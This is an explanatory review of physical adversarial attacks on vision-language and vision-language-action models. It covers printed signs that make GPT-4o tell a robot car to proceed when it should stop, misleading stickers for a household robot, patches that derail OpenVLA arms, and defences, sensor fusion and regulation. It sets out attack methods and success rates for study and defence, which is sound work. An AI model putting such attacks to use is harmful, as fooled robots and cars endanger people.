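In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs on systems that take their commands from a vision-language model. Using only the model's answers, their program searched for wording and colours that worked across many pictures of a scene. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. For the first three rows, the researchers added the signs digitally to pictures that the search had not used. For the last two, they printed the signs and photographed them with a small robot car's camera while another robot blocked the car's way. The right command was to stop, and the attacker wanted the model to tell the car to proceed.

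| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a landing site (digital) | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Finding a particular car (digital) | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Driving decisions (digital) | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Robot car, sign on the robot ahead (printed) | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robot car, sign beside the path (printed) | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

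The signs raised the attack success rate on driving decisions by 80 points for GPT-4o and 18 points for InternVL2.5. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to mislead on new pictures because it reads text better, which would mean that greater capability does not always make a model safer.

The robot car results count commands given in response to photographs, not collisions, and a car with a separate obstacle sensor might have stopped anyway. The comparison photos contained no sign, when a sign with harmless words would have been a better control. The digital tests partly fill this gap. In the landing task, signs with optimised colours but poorly chosen words misled GPT-4o only 6% of the time, so the presence of a sign was not enough. Well-chosen words succeeded 26% of the time in plain colours and 73% of the time in optimised colours. A developer who tests only one plain sign could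 therefore wrongly conclude that a model ignores signs.

Burbano and colleagues also used the model to steer a drone in a simulator. The drone always landed on the safer of two roofs when there was no sign, but with a sign it landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs.

### A wrong label in a robot's memory

Iranmanesh and Liu tested a simulated household robot that has to find an object, pick it up and deliver it. They put a sticker with the object's name along the robot's route, where the robot would see it before the real object.

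Without stickers, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 tasks, so counting every failure as a successful attack would give a 99% success rate even for a sticker that did nothing. Iranmanesh and Liu therefore kept only those 10 tasks and another 49 in which the robot failed only at the last step, putting the object down. With the stickers in place, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of these 59 tasks (68%). It took the sticker itself in 37 tasks and a knife in front of the sticker in the other three.

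In several runs, the robot saw the sticker, explored elsewhere, and then came back to it because the wrong label was still in its map. A car's memory makes false road signs more effective in the same way.

The result applies to a robot that the researchers made vulnerable by adding CLIP. The robot's original recogniser does not respond to text, and they added CLIP to represent other robots that use such models. Selecting the 59 tasks by an earlier run works only if the robot behaves the same way each time. Otherwise, some would fail on a second run without any sticker. The simulator also doesn't model contact between gripper and object, and a real gripper might struggle to pick up a flat sticker.

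### Scoring a sequence of movements

OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model from 2024, controls a robot arm by outputting seven values at each step. Three move the hand, three turn it, and one opens or closes the gripper. The model picks each movement value from 256 levels, and neighbouring levels produce almost the same movement. Counting every changed output as a successful attack, as testers do with classifiers, would therefore exaggerate the damage.

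Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, measure how far the movements deviate instead. Their normalised action discrepancy (NAD) is

$$\text{NAD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|a_i - a_i^{*}|}{d_i}$$

where *n* is the number of values scored, *a<sub>i</sub>* is the model's output, *a<sub>i</sub>*\* is the correct value and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the largest error possible. Suppose a value can range from −1 to 1 and should be 0.2. The largest possible error is 1.2, so an output of −0.4, which is off by 0.6, gives an NAD of 50%.

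A larger deviation does not always cause more failures. In simulation, one patch produced an NAD of 14% and another an NAD of 21% on the same axis of movement, but the robot failed 99.8% of its tasks with either patch. Testers therefore also report the task failure rate, the share of tasks that the robot does not finish within a time limit.

Task failure rates don't measure danger, because a robot that freezes and a robot that hits someone both fail. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) also counted the steps during which a simulated robot touched its surroundings. On long tasks, the robot averaged 8.9 such steps after an adversarial patch, 3.9 after a random patch and 0.5 with no patch. No object left the work area, and every failure they observed happened because the robot ran out of time. Counting steps does not distinguish a light touch from a hard blow, so a safety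 test would also need to measure force and record what the robot hit.

### Patches against robot arms

The table gives task failure rates in per cent on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. LIBERO-Long contains tasks with several stages. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster 2025 version of OpenVLA.

| Test | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long (Wang and colleagues) | 46.3 | 48.4 | 100.0 |
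| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long (Wu and colleagues) | 45.8 | 75.8 | 99.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Long (Wu and colleagues) | 9.0 | 20.0 | 91.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal (Wu and colleagues) | 6.0 | 5.0 | 80.0 |

OpenVLA fails almost half of the long tasks without any attack, so a failure rate of 100% means the patch added about 54 percentage points. In Wu and colleagues' test of the same model, a random patch added 30 points, more than half of the total effect. In the test by Wang and colleagues, a random patch added only 2 points. One likely reason is that they placed the patch where it did not cover the robot or any object. For OpenVLA-OFT, most of the damage clearly came from the patch's design.

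All of these results come from simulation, including some that Wang and colleagues label "physical", for which they computed the patch from recordings of real robots but tested it in the simulator. They also ran 100 trials with a real robot arm, and the attack succeeded in just over 43% of them. They give no failure rate for the real arm without a patch. In simulation, the ordinary failure rate was between 12% and 46%, depending on the set of tasks, so the patch could account for anything from almost none to most of the 43%.

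Wu and colleagues pasted their patch at a fixed place in the camera images. A printed patch would shift and change size in the images as the robot's wrist camera moved, which should make the attack harder.

### Damage that outlasts the patch

A detector can recover as soon as a patch leaves the picture, but by then a robot has already moved in response to it. To measure this lasting effect, Wu and colleagues removed the patch partway through a task and let the robot continue. They compared the results with runs in which they added random errors of the same size to the robot's movements.

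After the patch had influenced OpenVLA-OFT for two seconds, the robot went on to complete 36% of the long tasks. It completed 90% after random errors of the same size, 87% when those errors always pushed in the same direction, and 96% after a random patch. Neither the size of the errors nor their consistent direction therefore explains the damage, and Wu and colleagues did not find the cause. Every run kept its original time limit, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more time.

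A defence that detects and removes patches could work perfectly on each image and still act too late, so its developers should report its response time as well as how many patches it finds.

### Hardening and its effect on ordinary tasks

Wu and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on images with patches, teaching it to make the movements that the original model would make without them. During each test, they switched from the original model to the retrained one after a set delay and left the patch in view. They used only cases in which the robot could still have succeeded if the patch had disappeared. The table gives task success rates in per cent, with ranges covering three ways of choosing the training images, none of which was consistently best.

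| Tasks | Model | Switch after 0.4 s | Switch after 2 s | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | Original | 7.7 | 7.7 | 93.3 |
| LIBERO-Long | Retrained on patches | 41.0–48.7 | 20.5–21.8 | 90.0–93.3 |
| LIBERO-Goal | Original | 21.4 | 21.4 | 96.7 |
| LIBERO-Goal | Retrained on patches | 84.5–88.1 | 39.3–45.2 | 97.8–98.9 |

Retraining helped a great deal without clearly harming ordinary performance. However, each run of the ordinary test had only 30 tasks, so one extra failure lowers the success rate by 3.3 points, and the test could easily miss a small decline. Training on ordinary image distortions, such as changes in colour, did not help. The test patches were new to the retrained models, but the researchers did not recompute them against those models. Patches adapted in this way could do much more damage, as they did to many defended detectors.

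In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) come closer to full adversarial training, because they keep recomputing the patch as the model learns. They retrain only the part of OpenVLA that turns images into internal features, so that it produces similar features with and without a patch. They also train it to keep its features for ordinary images close to the original ones. They report that this made OpenVLA more robust in simulation, both to their own patches and to Wang and colleagues' untargeted ones.

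Defences against printed words are less developed. Burbano and colleagues only propose some, such as filters that check the image for instructions. Iranmanesh and Liu describe two methods for CLIP. One adds a learned token to each class name, and the other switches off the parts of the network that pass text on to the final answer. Both reduce errors but don't eliminate them. A car shouldn't ignore all text, because it has to read road signs, so developers also need to test whether a hardened model still follows genuine signs.

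### Missing benchmarks and newer models

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots built on large general-purpose models. They found that researchers usually test attacks and defences in their own setups, with no shared benchmark that covers both. LIBERO gives researchers a shared set of tasks, but results for random patches on LIBERO-Long differ widely, which suggests that testers also need to agree on the size and position of the patch.

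The papers' measures differed so much that the reviewers often used labels such as "high" and "medium" instead of numbers. They rated six of seven visual attacks on the models as highly effective. The six include Wang and colleagues' attack, so the same label covers both 100% failure in simulation and a 43% success rate on a real arm.

Gong and colleagues also found that few papers on defences measure how much the defences reduce ordinary performance, though such a reduction can itself be a safety problem in a robot. Most tests used simulations, recorded data or a small range of robots. Even where researchers had tried real robots, it was unclear whether the results would hold for other bodies, cameras and controllers. In a more recent study, *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues computed a patch from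 only the first part of a robot's run. They report that it significantly reduced task success in simulation and on real robots.

Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, InternVL2.5 and the open models that Cao and colleagues tested, and the robot results with detailed figures come from the OpenVLA family of 2024 and 2025. Developers therefore can't use these rates to predict how often a model from late 2026 would follow a printed sign. A newer model might be better at recognising that a sign is not a genuine instruction, but it might also read signs from farther away. Testers can measure the rate for a newer model without access to its internals, since Burbano and colleagues needed only a model's answers. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a similar approach for robots, computing a patch from only the movements that the model outputs.

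## Changes to objects and sensors, and requirements to test

A developer can learn from a single attack success rate that a model fails, but not what to change. Results broken down by distance, object and lighting are more useful because each kind of failure needs a different fix.

If a detector misses patterned signs only from far away, the signs may fill too few pixels, and a longer lens could help more than retraining. If the detector still finds them well before the car has to brake, the developer may not need to change anything. Failures on one type of object suggest that the training set has too few photos of that type, or that the object's design looks too much like another's. Failures in one kind of light may come from the camera's exposure. A model that fails in every condition probably needs adversarial training or help from another kind of sensor.

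The developer should first repeat the failed tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that false alarms in a simulator can lead engineers to work on the simulator's quirks instead of real defects. Tests with printed patterns can also mislead engineers. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), the patterns' effect varied erratically, with large spikes in some conditions.

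A remedy also has to suit the product. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, scores defences on whether they run in real time, adapt to new threats, give interpretable results and use few resources.

### From a table of failures to a retest

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, photographed three traffic signs in four conditions. They took nine photos of each sign in each condition, from three directions at distances of 0.5 to 1 m. They then took the same set of photos with a printed frame around each sign, designed to make the sign easier to recognise. The table gives the number of photos out of nine that a classifier got wrong, without and with the frame.

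| Sign | Ordinary | Snow | Bright light | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h limit | 5 → 4 | 5 → 4 | 6 → 5 | 8 → 5 |
| No entry | 1 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 5 → 3 |
| Straight or left | 5 → 4 | 6 → 3 | 7 → 3 | 6 → 2 |

Without the frame, the patch raised the number of errors on the "no entry" sign from one to five, which suggests that the classifier is vulnerable to attack on that sign. The classifier already misread the "straight or left" sign in five ordinary photos, and the patch added only one error. But with nine photos per condition, even the rise from one to five could be due to chance (p = 0.13 by Fisher's exact test).

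A developer with these results could proceed as follows:

1. Take many more photos, at the distances from which a car would see the signs, and add a plain patch as a control.
2. Build a retraining set to match the failures. For "straight or left", this means mainly ordinary photos, with extra ones in snow and bright light. For "no entry", it means adversarial training with patches. Other signs should carry patches too, so that a patch is no clue to the type of sign.
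3. Add the frame to any sign that the retrained model still misreads.
4. Compute new patterns against the retrained model and the framed sign together, then print them and photograph them in new places.

Suppose the retest has 60 photos for each pattern, and the model reads the sign correctly in all 60 matching photos without a pattern. The old patch now causes 3 errors, and a newly computed one causes 27. A developer who retested only the old patch would report a success rate of 5%, although the attack can reach at least 45%. If 24 of the 27 errors occurred in bright light, the developer would next examine the camera's exposure.

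### Patterns that help a model

The method behind such frames is the usual attack in reverse. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, write the two problems as

$$\delta_{adv} = \arg\max_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta), y), \qquad \delta_{unadv} = \arg\min_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

The symbols are the same as in adversarial training, with *δ* as the pattern. Each optimisation step now changes the pixel values in the direction that reduces the model's error, and the model stays the same.

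Salman and colleagues wanted to help models cope with fog, snow and poor cameras rather than attacks. On ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of digital distortion, a patch covering 5% of the image raised a classifier's accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points. In a simulator, a drone landed faster and more reliably on a pad with an optimised texture.

They also taped printed patches to four household objects and photographed them from various angles. Accuracy rose from 22% to 83% for a toy racing car, from 67% to 83% for a model plane, from 39% to 56% for a coffee pot and from 22% to 44% for an eggnog carton. The percentages are consistent with only 18 photos per object, so the gain for the racing car is convincing, but the smaller gains could be due to chance.

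The ImageNet patches worked at random positions in the image, not just on the object, so the classifier was probably recognising the patch itself. An attacker could exploit this by copying a pattern that a classifier recognises as a stop sign and sticking it on a wall. Developers of such patterns should therefore test them on empty walls and on the wrong objects.

The patterns may also help one model and harm another. Wang and colleagues computed a frame using one classifier, VGG, and the frame raised VGG's accuracy on small everyday images from 93% to almost 100%. The same frame lowered the accuracy of two other classifiers, ResNet from 95% to 84% and ShuffleNet to 70%. When they optimised the frame on four classifiers together, all four reached about 99%, but this doesn't show how well a fifth would do.

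In the photos of real signs, the classifier made 57 errors out of 108 on bare signs, 33 on signs with the frames, and 62 on signs with patterns made using Salman and colleagues' method. Wang and colleagues' average improvement of about 27 percentage points is relative to those patterns. Relative to bare signs, the improvement is 22 points. They describe no printed attack computed against the framed signs, so their result for adversarial patches is optimistic.

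### Redesigning the road sign

Later, Shua, David and Sharif redesigned the symbols on seven warning and prohibition signs (*Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, 2024). For each sign, their program chose either the original symbol or one of five alternatives, such as a different picture of a bicycle. It then adjusted the symbol's colour while adversarially training a classifier on the redesigned signs.

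They tested the result with four small stickers covering about 5% of the image. Accuracy under attack was 67.5% with the standard symbols and 83.9% with the new ones, and accuracy without an attack rose from 95.8% to 97.1%. Most of the improvement came from the colours. A classifier trained from scratch on the new signs did almost as well, which matters because many companies would have to train their own models on a public sign. All the attacks were digital, on computer-generated images.

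People could still read signs redesigned to resist stickers. In an online study of 108 people, those who saw the redesigned signs identified 93% correctly, compared with 94% for those who saw standard signs. However, the participants had just seen a key to the symbols, which a driver wouldn't have. The researchers also excluded ten people with unusually low scores, some of whom may have struggled with the new designs.

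*RED* (Yang, 2024) replaces the plain background of a sign with a grid of coloured squares. The classifier takes a vote over small parts of the image, as smoothed vision transformers do. Voting works poorly on ordinary signs, where a small part may be plain red. With only 13% of the image visible, the classifier's accuracy on a set of American signs was 50% with the current design and 96% with a 3 by 3 grid.

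With the full vote, accuracy on the American signs was 99% without an attack, 99% with a patch covering 10% of the image and 95% with one covering 30%. Accuracy on ordinary signs in the same conditions was 82%, 75% and 63%. Yang also printed eight redesigned signs and took about 50 photos of each. Accuracy under attack was between 93% and 99%. The paper does not make clear whether the attack patches were printed too.

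One of Yang's results suggests that the attacks were too weak. With the voting defence, accuracy on ordinary German signs was 84% without an attack and 91% with a 10% patch. An attacker can always leave a sign alone, so accuracy under the worst attack can't be higher than accuracy without one. Yang also doesn't report testing whether drivers can read the coloured signs, which should be done before any road trial.

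Redesign suits objects that a public body or manufacturer controls, such as signs, landing pads and factory parts. It can't protect pedestrians, because they choose their own clothes.

### Checking the camera against other sensors

A car can also compare its camera's output with that of a different kind of sensor. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points showing the shapes around the car. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and works in fog and rain, but it shows less detail. A sticker changes an object's colours but not its shape, so it barely affects lidar. A second ordinary camera offers less protection because it records the same print, though a pattern that works only from a narrow range of angles may not fool both cameras.

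Some systems combine the raw data from several sensors before looking for objects. Others run a separate detector on each sensor and compare the results, so they need a rule for disagreements. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both sensors to hide a real obstacle, but only one sensor to create a false one. If the car brakes only when both report one, the reverse is true.

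Lidar helps little with the meaning of a sign, because it records shape much better than colour. A commentary in the AI Incident Database suggests checking the signs a camera reads against a map of stored GPS locations. This could expose a false stop sign on a shirt or a real one that the camera missed. But it would also flag genuine temporary signs at roadworks as false, so the car can't rely on the map alone.

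These checks assume that no attack fools all the sensors at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, challenged this assumption with a 3D-printed object. They started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved points on its surface until the detection software missed it. Changing the shape affects both the lidar data and the camera image. The attack required full knowledge of the software, which came from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware.

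With a lidar mounted on a real vehicle, the software missed the printed object in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature scene, both lidar and camera detection missed the object at 85% to 90% of 20 random positions. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs and an ordinary cone in none.

This shows that combining a camera with lidar does not guarantee protection against an attack. It is weaker evidence of what would happen in real traffic, because the 108 frames are not independent trials, the physical test of both sensors was done in miniature, and the crashes were simulated. The attack also did not target radar, which many cars use for emergency braking.

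A newer attack needs only the detectors' boxes and confidence scores. In *Agent-OBJ* (November 2026), Li, Du and colleagues had a language model repeatedly edit the description of a pedestrian, from which an image generator built a 3D figure. They inserted the figures into the pictures and lidar data of recorded street scenes. A camera detector and a detector that combines camera and lidar both missed the figure in 64% of trials, compared with 1% for an ordinary generated pedestrian.

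Adding lidar did not make detection more robust here. The combined detector missed 96% of the adversarial figures, while the camera detector missed 68%. Part of the reason may be the scoring, which counted a figure as missed unless a 3D box overlapped it with an IoU above 0.5. A detector could detect a pedestrian but place the box slightly wrong, and this would count as a miss. The combined detector also missed 20% of the ordinary figures by this measure. Nobody has printed these figures, so the attack is still untested on real sensors.

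Li and colleagues also report results for the 2021 attack on their detectors, but two of the rates are inconsistent. They say the attack fooled both detectors in 20.9% of trials and the camera detector in only 18.6%, although any trial that fools both must also fool the camera detector.

Adding sensors does not rule out such attacks. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception and describes an attack that interferes with camera, lidar and radar at once. Few of the 48 studies examine combined sensors, and real-world testing is limited. Extra sensors still make an attack harder, since a printed sticker is no longer enough, but developers have to test the combined system with objects designed to fool all of its sensors.

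### Who runs or requires physical tests

DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped fund Salman and colleagues' work. Its programme on Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) released shared tools for testing defences, including the APRICOT photos of printed patches, but placed no obligation on manufacturers. A later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a team that attacks military AI systems under realistic conditions. DARPA lists physical patches among the threats, but the programme does not cover civilian products.

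NIST's 2025 taxonomy describes physical attacks, including the adversarial eyeglasses and the stickered stop sign. It is voluntary guidance and requires no tests.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. Developers must address threats including adversarial examples "where appropriate", but the article doesn't mention printed patterns or prescribe a physical test. Article 9 requires testing and permits tests in real-world conditions.

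The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for its list of high-risk uses, which includes some biometric identification and safety components for managing road traffic. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The consolidated text gives the date in force. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which fall under separate vehicle approval rules. The Act only obliges the Commission to take its requirements into account when adding to those rules.

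In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. Like other ISO documents, it is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it, so it can't by itself oblige a manufacturer to run a physical test. A buyer who wants one can require it in the contract and specify the pattern sizes, distances, lighting, and number of trials, along with a retest using newly computed patterns whenever the model changes.
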